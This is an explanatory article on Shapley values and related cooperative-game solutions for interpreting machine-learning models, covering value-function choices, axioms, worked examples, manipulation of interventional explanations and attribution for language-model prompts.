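# Shapley values and other cooperative-game solutions in the interpretation of machine-learning models

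## What does the Shapley value compute, and how does a model become a game?

Cooperative game theory studies how the members of a group can divide what they produce together. One of its best-known rules is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It gives each member the average amount by which the group's worth changes when that member joins. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the rule for people who want to understand or audit a model. They use it to divide credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, or credit for the model's accuracy among its training examples.

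A *player* is any unit that receives credit, and it need not be a person or have interests. A *coalition* is any subset of the players, including the empty set and the full set. A *value function* v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, so a game with n players consists of 2ⁿ numbers. An *allocation* is a list of each player's share, and a *solution concept* is a rule that selects an allocation, or a set of them, for every game. The Shapley value is a solution concept that always selects exactly one allocation.

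An allocation is *efficient* when its shares add up to v(all players) − v(no players). Game theorists usually assume that the empty coalition is worth zero, but a model with no information about a case still has a default prediction. This difference is harmless because, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out, subtracting v(no players) from every coalition's worth does not change how much any player adds by joining.

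### Turning a model into a game

To turn a trained model into a game, an analyst has to define a value function by choosing what the players are, what quantity to explain, and what replaces an absent player.

A player can be a single column of a table or something else, such as part of an image. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2025) divides an image into small regions and treats each as a player. The quantity divided among the players can be the model's output for one case, its error on that case, or its performance over a whole dataset. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys several kinds of games, and the table below compares some typical ones.

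| Players | Quantity explained | When a player is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values of one case | The model's output for that case | The output is an average over values the feature could have taken |
| Input features | Fit on test data | The model trains without that feature |
| Training examples | Fit on test data | The model trains without that example |
| Models in an ensemble | Financial gain from the predictions | The other models predict alone |

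The hardest part of turning a model into a game is defining what happens when a feature is absent, because most trained models cannot run with an input missing. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 explanation methods that remove features and found that they handle absence in many different ways. Some fill in zeros or a default value, some average over a distribution of plausible values, and others train a separate model for every subset of features. Each choice produces a different game from the same model and prediction. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) stress that two value functions can agree on the full set of features, where both equal the model's prediction, and differ on smaller coalitions. Any efficient allocation then divides the same prediction in both games, but the individual shares can differ.

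Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the construction with a very small classifier, the logical expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. The players are the two input values, and the quantity to be explained is the result. For an absent input, they average over 0 and 1 with equal weight. With both inputs absent, the expected result is 3/4, since three of the four possible combinations give 1. With one or both inputs present, the result is always 1. Subtracting the starting point of 3/4 completes the game, in which the empty coalition is worth 0 and every other coalition is worth 1/4.

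Štrumbelj and Kononenko chose the example to expose a fault in earlier explanation methods, which masked one input at a time. When both inputs are 1, masking either one leaves the result at 1, so those methods gave both inputs zero credit, even though together they raised the expected result by 1/4. The Shapley value gives each input 1/8.

### Three ways to write the same number

The *marginal contribution* of player i to coalition S is v(S with i) − v(S). Imagine that the players enter one at a time, in some order, and that each receives its marginal contribution to the coalition already present. The Shapley value is the average of these payments over all n! orders:

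$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here π runs over the orders and P is the set of players who come before i in the order π.

A model that scores a patient's risk from body temperature in Celsius (A), the same temperature in Fahrenheit (B), and heart rate (C) can be treated as a game with three players. In this example, either temperature raises the score by 10 points, and adding the other changes nothing. Heart rate adds 6 points, but only when the model also has a temperature. If v is the number of points a set of features adds to the score, then v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 10, v(C) = 0, and v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 16.

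| Joining order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The Shapley values are (6, 6, 4). Every row adds up to 16 because the marginal contributions in any order are the successive changes in value as the coalition grows from empty to full. The Shapley values are the averages of these rows, so they also add up to 16, which is why the Shapley value is efficient.

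Many orders repeat the same calculation. Player C's contribution to {A, B} is 6 whether A or B came first. Grouping the orders by the coalition that precedes i gives the subset form:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}q(S)\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),\qquad q(S)=\frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}$$

N is the set of all players and |S| is the number of players in S. The weight q(S) is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, it equals 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Player C therefore gets 0/3 + 6/6 + 6/6 + 6/3 = 4. Il Idrissi and colleagues write the weights in a more readable way. They average a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of a given size, then average those results over the sizes. Each size from 0 to n − 1 counts equally, however many coalitions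 it contains.

The third form starts from coalitions instead of players. The *Harsanyi dividend* of a coalition, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of its worth that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. With v(no players) set to zero, the dividends follow one after another from the smallest coalitions upwards:

$$\Delta(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}\Delta(T)$$

In the patient game, A and B each have a dividend of 10, and C has 0. A and B together are worth only 10, so the dividend of AB is 10 − 20 = −10. A negative dividend like this indicates redundancy. AC and BC each have a dividend of 6. The dividends of all the smaller coalitions add up to 22, but the full set is worth 16, so the dividend of ABC is −6. This corrects for counting the heart-rate bonus twice, once with each temperature, when the model adds it only once.

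The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta(S)}{|S|}$$

For A this is 10 − 10/2 + 6/2 − 6/3 = 6, and for C it is 6/2 + 6/2 − 6/3 = 4, as before.

### Why simpler scores disagree

One shortcut is to credit each player with its stand-alone worth, v(i), which gives (10, 10, 0), so the temperatures get all the credit. Another is *leave-one-out*, the drop in v when one player leaves the full set. This gives (0, 0, 6), which reverses the ranking and gives all the credit to heart rate.

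Both shortcuts use correct numbers from the game, but each uses only one marginal contribution per player. Stand-alone worth is what a player adds when it comes first, so each thermometer reading gets the full 10 points and heart rate gets 0. Leave-one-out is what a player adds when it comes last. The other temperature reading is then already present, so each reading gets 0, while heart rate gets its full bonus of 6. The totals are also wrong, since stand-alone worth sums to 20 points and leave-one-out to 6, while the actual total is 16.

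The three methods differ in how they count dividends. Stand-alone worth counts only the dividends of single players. Leave-one-out gives each player the full amount of every dividend it has a part in, which for A is 10 − 10 + 6 − 6 = 0. Leave-one-out scores do not add up to the total because they count a two-player dividend twice and a three-player dividend three times, whereas the Shapley value counts each dividend once.

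Economists have long used people's marginal contributions to the full group to set their payments, but Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, notes that these payments generally don't add up to the total. He describes a solution that he and Andreu Mas-Colell published the year before. It assigns every game a single number P, its *potential*, with P = 0 for the empty game, and pays each player the drop in P when that player leaves. The payments must add up to the game's worth, both in the game itself and in every smaller game inside it. Only one P meets this requirement, and the resulting payments are the Shapley values. Each Shapley value is therefore a leave-one-out difference in potential instead of worth. In the patient game, the potentials are 10, 10 and 0 for the single players A, B and C, 15 for AB, 13 for AC and for BC, and 19 for all three. Removing A lowers the potential by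 19 − 13 = 6, and removing C lowers it by 19 − 15 = 4.

### The axioms and two uniqueness theorems

Averaging over orders is one of infinitely many ways to divide credit. The usual argument for it is a proof that no other rule satisfies a certain set of axioms, which are properties that a fair rule ought to have. Modern accounts normally list four axioms.

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to v(all players) − v(no players).
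- *Symmetry*: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them receive equal shares.
- *Null player*: a player whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero receives zero.
- *Linearity*: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares.

The null-player axiom applies only to a player that adds nothing to any coalition. Heart rate is worth nothing alone, and the second temperature adds nothing once all the other features are present, but neither is a null player, because each adds something to some other coalition.

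Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only solution concept that satisfies all four axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives his original three axioms, in which a single efficiency condition covers both efficiency and the null-player axiom.

Czarnecki and colleagues sketch the proof, which is short once the dividends are defined. A *unanimity game* is worth 1 to any coalition that contains all of some fixed group R, and 0 to every other coalition. Players outside R are null players, so they get nothing. Players inside R are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency fixes each share at 1/|R|. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with the dividends as weights. By linearity, each player's share in the full game is the same weighted sum of their shares in the unanimity games, so each dividend must be split equally among the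 members of its group.

That argument relies heavily on linearity, the axiom with the least direct link to fairness. The game theorist H. Peyton Young did without it by using a condition called *strong monotonicity*, which compares two games with the same players. If a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in the first game as in the second, the player's share must be at least as large too. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985) shows that the Shapley value is the only efficient, symmetric solution concept that meets this condition. The null-player axiom and linearity then follow. Hart finds it surprising that linearity does, since none of Young's conditions involves adding games together.

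An earlier working paper, Young (1982), *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, observes that the proof needs only part of the condition, namely that a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, turns this into a method that works on the patient game in a few lines. Player C contributes 0 to the empty coalition and 6 to every other. Suppose that in a second game single players are worth 0, pairs are worth 6 and all three together are worth 12. C's marginal contributions are the same in both games, so C's share must be the same too. All three players are interchangeable in the second game, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 4, and C must therefore also receive 4 in the patient game. That leaves 12 points for A and B, who are duplicates, so symmetry gives them 6 each, which produces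 the same (6, 6, 4) without averaging over orders.

The working paper proved the theorem for games in which separate groups never lose value by merging. The patient game is not one of these, because A and B are worth 10 each alone but only 10 together. Pintér credits the 1985 article with proving the theorem for all games, the version needed for models with redundant inputs.

### From regression to SHAP

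Early uses of the Shapley value in data analysis served several purposes. The earliest method in Covert and colleagues' catalogue is Shapley Net Effects, which Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin published in 2001. It fits a separate linear regression for every subset of the explanatory variables and divides the quality of the fit among the variables. In 2004 Alon Keinan and colleagues used the value to locate functions in biological and artificial neural networks, and in 2007 a group led by Shay Cohen adapted that work to choose features for a model.

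Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions of any classifier. They started from their 2009 method rather than from Shapley's axioms. That method measured how a prediction changes across all subsets of feature values, retraining the classifier for each subset. Their 2010 paper avoided retraining by averaging over the values of absent features. It attributed part of the change in the prediction to every group of feature values, as an interaction, and divided each interaction equally among the group, on the grounds that it would not exist without all of them. These interactions are Harsanyi dividends under another name, and the paper proved that the resulting scores are Shapley values. To reduce computation, it estimated the scores from a random sample of joining orders.

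Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee extended this method in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) to unify and justify a range of other explanation techniques. Their 2017 paper introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and defined a class of methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one score per feature. According to Covert and colleagues, it showed that four existing techniques are related to SHAP: LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction; DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through a neural network; and Quantitative Input Influence, which already used Shapley values. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the original form of SHAP as setting v(S) to the model's expected output given the values of the features in S.

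In 2020, Covert and colleagues listed eleven methods that summarise a feature's influence by its Shapley value. Six of them, including SHAP and both of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's methods, all explain a single prediction but differ in what they substitute for a missing feature.

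## What does it mean to leave out an input feature?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that split a prediction into one score per feature, describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based explanation. For input features, choosing a value function means choosing what replaces the features outside S, and most methods use one of four constructions.

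### Four ways to remove a feature

Write f for the model, x for the case to explain, and x_S for that case's values on the features in S. The simplest construction takes the absent features from a fixed reference input x′, called a *baseline*:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

Here S̄ stands for the features outside S. The scores divide f(x) − f(x′), so they explain why the model's output differs between this case and the reference. The choice of reference matters because a feature that has the same value in both always gets a score of zero, however heavily the model relies on it. If the reference for an image is solid black, for example, black pixels always get zero.

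The *interventional* value function, also called marginal, replaces the single reference with an average over the data:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\right]$$

In the interventional approach, the features in S keep their values from x, and the others take their values from a randomly chosen row of the dataset, whether or not the combination makes sense. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes this calculation as a baseline game with a random baseline. Because the Shapley value is linear, a feature's interventional score is its average score over all the baselines.

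The *conditional* value function, also called observational, averages only over cases that match x on the features in S:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

In the patient example, suppose the Celsius reading is 39 °C and the Fahrenheit reading is left out. The interventional average pairs 39 °C with other patients' Fahrenheit readings, such as 98.6 °F, a combination no real patient could have. The conditional average uses only 102.2 °F, the same temperature in Fahrenheit. When features are independent, the two averages are equal.

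The fourth construction is to train a new model on only the features in S and use its prediction as v(S). This requires up to 2ⁿ models, and it explains what the learning procedure can extract from each set of features rather than how one finished model works. If the new models minimise squared error and have plenty of data, their predictions approach the average outcome among cases that match x_S. Retraining then gives nearly the same game as conditioning if the original model was accurate.

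| Construction | What the scores explain |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Why the output differs from the output for one reference case |
| Interventional | How the output changes when someone sets some inputs and leaves the rest to vary as usual |
| Conditional | How the expected output changes when someone learns the values of some features |
| Retraining | How the prediction changes when the learning procedure has more features to work with |

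### One prediction, three sets of scores

Il Idrissi and colleagues use a small model that makes the differences easy to calculate:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$$

Suppose that both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5, and that the case to explain is (2, 0), for which the prediction is 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. The product X₁X₂ averages 0.5, the same as the correlation, so the average prediction is also 0.5. When one input equals t, the other averages t/2.

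With a baseline of (0, 0), the empty coalition is worth f(0, 0) = 0. The first input alone is worth f(2, 0) = 2, the second alone is worth f(0, 0) = 0, and both together are worth 2.

In the interventional game, the empty coalition is worth the average prediction, 0.5. With x₁ fixed at 2, the output is 2 + X₂ + 2X₂. Since X₂ averages 0 over the whole dataset, this coalition is worth 2. With x₂ fixed at 0, the output is X₁, which averages 0.

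The conditional game differs in the value of only one coalition. Among cases where x₁ = 2, the second input averages 1, so the coalition containing only the first input is worth 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. Among cases where x₂ = 0, the first input averages 0, so the coalition containing only the second input is still worth 0.

| Construction | v(neither) | v(x₁ only) | v(x₂ only) | v(both) | Shapley values |
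|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | (1.75, −0.25) |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | (3.25, −1.75) |

The last column averages each feature's contribution over the two joining orders. In the conditional game, x₁ adds 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 when it comes first and 2 − 0 = 2 when it comes second, which averages to 3.25. x₂ adds 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 when it comes first and 2 − 5 = −3 when it comes second, which averages to −1.75. In the interventional game, x₁ adds 1.5 or 2, and x₂ adds −0.5 or 0.

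The conditional score for x₂ is large and negative because a high x₁ usually comes with a high x₂. Someone who knows only that x₁ = 2 expects an output of 5, and learning that x₂ = 0 lowers that to 2. The score reflects this change in expectation, even though x₂ = 0 is an average value and contributes nothing to the formula. The interventional score does not include this change. It is only −0.25, which comes from the 0.5 that the correlation adds to the average prediction.

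### True to the model or true to the data

The conditional expectations in the original definition of SHAP are hard to estimate, so its developers approximated them with interventional averages by assuming that features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was conceptually right and the definition wrong. They warned other researchers against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

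Their main example is a model that returns its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always equal. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the inputs is 1/2. In the conditional game, knowing either input determines the other, so each gets 1/4, even though the model never uses x₂. In the interventional game, x₁ gets the full 1/2 and x₂ gets zero.

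The conditional result is consistent with the null-player axiom, which applies to the game v rather than the model f. In the conditional game, x₂ adds 1/2 to the empty coalition, so it is not a null player. Sundararajan and Najmi use a different requirement, Dummy, under which a feature that the model does not use must get zero. Baseline and interventional scores meet this requirement, but conditional scores can fail it.

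Janzing and colleagues also give a causal argument, which distinguishes a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the program. The actual features may influence one another, but the output depends only on the numbers entered, and each of those can be changed separately. Setting the inputs in S to x_S therefore leaves the other inputs with their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is exactly the interventional average. In Judea Pearl's notation, this is the expected output given do(X_S = x_S), where "do" means setting a variable rather than observing it. The argument does not require knowing how the features affect each other in the world.

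Conditional scores are also hard to estimate in practice. The most direct estimate of v(S) averages the model's output over the training examples that match x on S. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that continuous measurements rarely repeat, so often the only match is x itself. Whichever feature enters first then gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and all the features end up with equal scores regardless of the model. They tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients, using a linear model that used only three of ten features. The conditional scores gave credit to the seven unused features, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Counting near matches as matches helped, but the scores then depended on how near a match had to be.

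Supporters of conditioning point out that interventional averages rely on unrealistic inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values for risk management because interventional ones can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. Covert and colleagues argue that conditioning is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. Bénard (2025) notes in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* that an accurate model can still be wrong in regions where it had almost no training data. The interventional average depends heavily on those regions.

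Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, proposed that each side is right for a different purpose. Interventional scores are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional scores are true to the data because they spread credit among correlated features that carry the same information. For a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from its average. If the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and every input averages 0, the interventional scores at (1, 1, 1) are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations between inputs. As the correlation between x₂ and x₃ approaches 1, their conditional scores both approach 2.5.

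The researchers illustrated the two purposes with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because setting a feature to its average changes a linear model's score by exactly the feature's interventional value.

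In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did. But interventional scores did about as well when the researchers switched to an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds. For scientific discovery, an analyst may be able to get the benefit of conditioning by choosing a different model.

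Credit for unused features can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people without giving it their body mass index. The conditional scores still credited body mass index, because it correlates with features the model did use. The same effect could reveal that a lender's model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model uses the attribute directly. A conditional score cannot distinguish direct from indirect use, but an auditor can do so by checking which inputs the model takes.

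*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) gives another option to analysts who know how the features affect one another in the world. It applies the "do" operation to the real features, so changing one also changes whatever it causes. In the worked example, if x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ to 2 raises the average of x₂ to 1, and the scores are (3.25, −1.75), as in the conditional game. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₁ does not change x₂, and the scores are (1.75, −0.25), as in the interventional game. For the same model and data, the explanation therefore depends on the direction of causation, which analysts may not be able to determine from the data alone.

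### Impossible inputs and manipulated explanations

Interventional scores depend on a model's outputs for impossible inputs. A developer can change those outputs, and so manipulate the explanation, without changing any decision about a real case.

The example with two identical binary inputs shows how. Suppose the model returns 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), the only combinations that occur. Let a be its output at (1, 0) and b its output at (0, 1). For the case (1, 1), the empty coalition is worth 1/2, x₁ alone is worth (1 + a)/2, x₂ alone is worth (1 + b)/2, and both together are worth 1. The interventional Shapley values are

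$$\phi_1=\frac{1+a-b}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{1+b-a}{4}$$

All the credit goes to x₁ when a = 1 and b = 0, and to x₂ when a = 0 and b = 1. If x₁ is a protected attribute and x₂ is a harmless-looking stand-in for it, a developer can reduce the protected attribute's score to zero without changing any applicant's decision. The scores still describe the altered function correctly, but an auditor can't tell from them whether the decisions follow the protected attribute. The conditional scores are 1/4 each in both versions, because they never use the outputs at (1, 0) or (0, 1).

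With more features, a developer could also add a check that recognises unrealistic combinations and applies an innocent-looking rule to them. Many coalitions produce such combinations, so this rule would strongly influence the scores. Il Idrissi and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Xin, Hooker and Huang on adversarial attacks against partial dependence plots. These plots show the model's average output as one feature varies, which is the interventional value of a single-feature coalition.

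Conditional scores can also be manipulated, because they depend on how someone estimates the distribution of the missing features. Baseline scores are even easier to manipulate, since someone who wants to hide a feature's influence can set its score to zero by choosing a baseline that matches the case on that feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a compromise that keeps the interventional calculation but fills in absent features only with values that give realistic inputs.

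### Oblique projections

Il Idrissi and colleagues object to conditional scores for another reason. In the worked example, the general formula for the conditional score of x₁, with correlation ρ, is

$$\phi_1=x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\left(x_1+x_1^2-x_2-x_2^2-1\right)+\frac{x_1x_2}{2}$$

The squared terms come from the correlation between the inputs, which lets each stand in for the other. The model itself doesn't contain these terms. The researchers propose a value function that accounts for the correlation but keeps the features' effects separate.

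This approach splits the model into a constant, one function for each single feature, one for each pair, and so on, and defines v(S) as the sum of the functions that involve only features in S. These functions are the game's Harsanyi dividends. To make the split unique, each function must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. For instance, a pair's function cannot contain anything that either feature could predict alone. In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) proved that exactly one such split exists if no group of features completely determines another, which rules out the two thermometer readings, and if the statistical dependence between groups is not too strong.

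A conditional expectation is an *orthogonal projection* of the model's output. It finds the function of the features in S that is closest to that output, so it includes whatever those features can predict about the absent ones. The new value function is an *oblique projection*, which discards the other functions in the split, including the parts that the features in S could predict. The two agree for every model and every coalition only when the features are independent.

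Bénard gives the formulas needed for the worked example. When ρ = 0.5, the product x₁x₂ contributes 0.4(x₁² − 1) to the function for x₁ and 0.4(x₂² − 1) to the function for x₂. At (2, 0) these are 1.2 and −0.4. Adding the model's own terms, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, gives 3.2 and −0.4. The constant is the average prediction, 0.5. The constant and the three functions must add up to the prediction of 2, so the function for the pair is 2 − 0.5 − 3.2 + 0.4 = −1.3. The Shapley value splits this equally between the two features, so the final scores are 3.2 − 0.65 = 2.55 and −0.4 − 0.65 = −1.05. They fall between the interventional and the conditional scores.

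Il Idrissi and colleagues (2025) give a simpler answer, x₁ + x₁x₂/2 for the first input and x₂ + x₁x₂/2 for the second. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, these scores are 2 and 0, which add up to 2 instead of the required 1.5. The formulas are correct for independent inputs, but when the inputs are correlated, x₁ alone predicts part of the product x₁x₂, so the product cannot count as a pure interaction. The oblique scores therefore do not reproduce the model's written formula as neatly as the paper suggests.

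A more important advantage, which Bénard proves for models built from decision trees, is that a version of this split gives zero to the same unused features as the interventional game does, while relying on the real distribution of the inputs. The 2023 paper worked out the formulas only for two binary inputs and named estimation as the main obstacle to practical use. Bénard's TreeHFD algorithm estimates the split for tree models from a sample of data. On nine public datasets, the estimated functions reproduced the models' outputs with an error of 3% or less of the output's variance.

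Bénard also tested TreeSHAP, the widely used SHAP algorithm for tree models, on simulated data with six correlated inputs. For most of the functions he compared, its results were closer to the oblique split than to the interventional or conditional one, but they did not converge to it as the sample grew. Scott Lundberg had told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the algorithm implicitly fills in absent features from a distribution generated by the tree itself. People who use TreeSHAP may therefore get scores from a game that matches none of the textbook definitions.

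### From one prediction to a whole dataset

SHAP gives *local* explanations, with a separate game for each prediction. *Global* methods play a single game for the whole dataset.

SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, divides a model's accuracy. Let f_S be the conditional average of the model's output given the features in S, and let ℓ be a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome Y. A coalition's worth is the amount by which its features reduce the expected loss:

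$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\emptyset,Y)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\right]$$

*Shapley effects* divide the variance of the model's output instead and do not use the true outcomes at all:

$$v(S)=\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\right)$$

In the worked example, the total variance is 4.25, and either input alone explains 2.75. Each input therefore gets (2.75 + 1.5)/2 = 2.125. The two inputs matter equally over the whole dataset, even though their scores at (2, 0) are very different.

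If the model is perfectly accurate apart from random noise in the outcomes, and the loss is squared error, the two global games are identical. They differ when the model makes mistakes. If a model has learned to use a column of pure noise, for example, Shapley effects give that column positive credit because it changes the output, while SAGE gives it a negative score because it makes the predictions worse. Shapley effects are therefore the right measure for finding what drives a model's behaviour, and SAGE is the right one for deciding which features to keep.

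In global explanations, as in local ones, a feature that the model ignores can get credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the model X₁ + X₂ with a third feature that the model ignores but that has correlation ρ with X₁. The third feature's Shapley effect is ρ²/4 of the total variance, or about 20% when the correlation is 0.9.

### Prompts and retrieved text

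For a language model, the players can be single tokens (words or pieces of words), sentences, or whole documents that a search system has retrieved and added to the prompt. *TokenShapley* (2025) attributes answers to individual tokens of the context, while *TracLLM* (2025) works with longer texts in a long context. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses the symptoms in a medical question as players.

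The usual way to remove text is to delete it, which amounts to using empty text as a fixed baseline. The alternative is to put a placeholder in the gap, which preserves the layout but adds text that may affect the model's output. Either method can create unusual inputs. People rarely write prompts with random words missing, so the model's response to one may be poor evidence of how it handles the full prompt. Removing an entire retrieved document is less of a problem, because search systems routinely supply different numbers of documents.

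The model's response is text, so the analyst also has to turn it into a number. TracLLM sets v(S) to 1 if the model still produces the original answer from the texts in S, and to 0 otherwise. It analyzes one case where any of several texts is enough to produce the answer, and another where the model needs all of them. With two such texts, each gets a Shapley value of 1/2 in both cases, while leave-one-out gives each text 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The Shapley value credits redundant sources, as it did the two thermometer readings, but it does not show whether the sources duplicate or complement each other.

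Naudot and colleagues use a more gradual measure. They ask the model for a diagnosis using only the symptoms in S, convert the answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare that list with the one for the answer to the full prompt. The more similar the two answers, the higher v(S). Because v(S) measures similarity to the full-prompt answer rather than correctness, a symptom that led the model to a wrong diagnosis can get a high score.

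Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers and v(S) is no longer a fixed number. Naudot and colleagues show that this breaks efficiency. In the Shapley formula, the worth of each intermediate coalition appears with both plus and minus signs, and these terms cancel when the scores are added up. They don't cancel if the program generates a new answer each time it needs a coalition's worth. With two players, suppose the first player's stand-alone worth is 0.8 in the calculation of the first player's score and 0.6 in the calculation of the second's. The scores then add up to 0.1 more than they should.

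The same paper finds that the symmetry and null-player axioms still hold, but only in a limited sense. The null-player axiom gives a symptom a score of zero if adding it never changes the measured values. With random answers, those values usually do change, so a symptom with no real influence can still get a nonzero score.

The remedy is to store the first result for each coalition and reuse it. The stored numbers form an ordinary game, so all the axioms hold again, and the program calls the model less often. Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing one result can make the model look more consistent than it is. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise, and storing the averages also restores the efficiency axiom.

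Another approach is to score the original response instead of generating new ones. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the probability the model assigns to each token of that response, given the preceding text. An analyst can build a Shapley game in the same way by setting v(S) to the log-probability of the original response when the prompt contains only S. Repeated calculations then give the same value, apart from small numerical differences. The resulting attributions explain why the model was likely to give that response, but they don't show what it would have written instead.

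Evaluations of these methods have been small. Naudot and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4.1 mini, on lists of symptoms and timed each method on prompts with four to ten symptoms. They also measured how closely faster methods matched the scores from the full calculation without storage. Storing results gave the most stable agreement, leave-one-out scores fluctuated considerably, and a method that considered three neighbouring symptoms at a time fell in between. This comparison doesn't test whether the scores identify the symptoms that led to the diagnosis. The experiments in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* covered seven prompts and eight models, including GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, with one response for each combination. Some prompts were deliberately confusing or deceptive, and in others the relevant information appeared in different positions.

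Much larger models that reason at length before answering are harder to study this way, because every coalition requires a separate run that includes all of the model's reasoning. Naudot and colleagues suggest treating the steps of that reasoning as players too, which would show how much each step contributes to the final answer.

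## Do the axioms justify the Shapley value as an explanation?

Once an analyst has chosen a value function, only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. That makes it a good explanation only if the axioms are ones an explanation should satisfy. Shapley designed them for dividing a payoff among players, who have a stake in getting a fair share. Since features have no such stake, each axiom needs a defence based on what people want to know about a model.

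### What each axiom requires

When people share money, *efficiency* means that they hand out exactly what they earned. For a model, it means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the default prediction. This gives the scores a unit, so heart rate's score of 4 in the patient game means 4 of the 16 points. But a measure can be useful without adding up to the total. Leave-one-out scores add up to only 6 in that game, yet they correctly show how far the risk score would fall if one feature were missing.

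*Symmetry* prevents favouritism when the players are people, but when they are features, its effect depends on how the analyst divides the inputs into players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding an exact copy of one feature can change the scores of the others, even if every prediction stays the same. In the patient game, the Fahrenheit reading is such a copy of the Celsius one. With both readings, temperature gets 12 points in total and heart rate gets 4. If the analyst lists temperature only once, temperature gets 13 and heart rate gets 3. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree because they divided its inputs differently.

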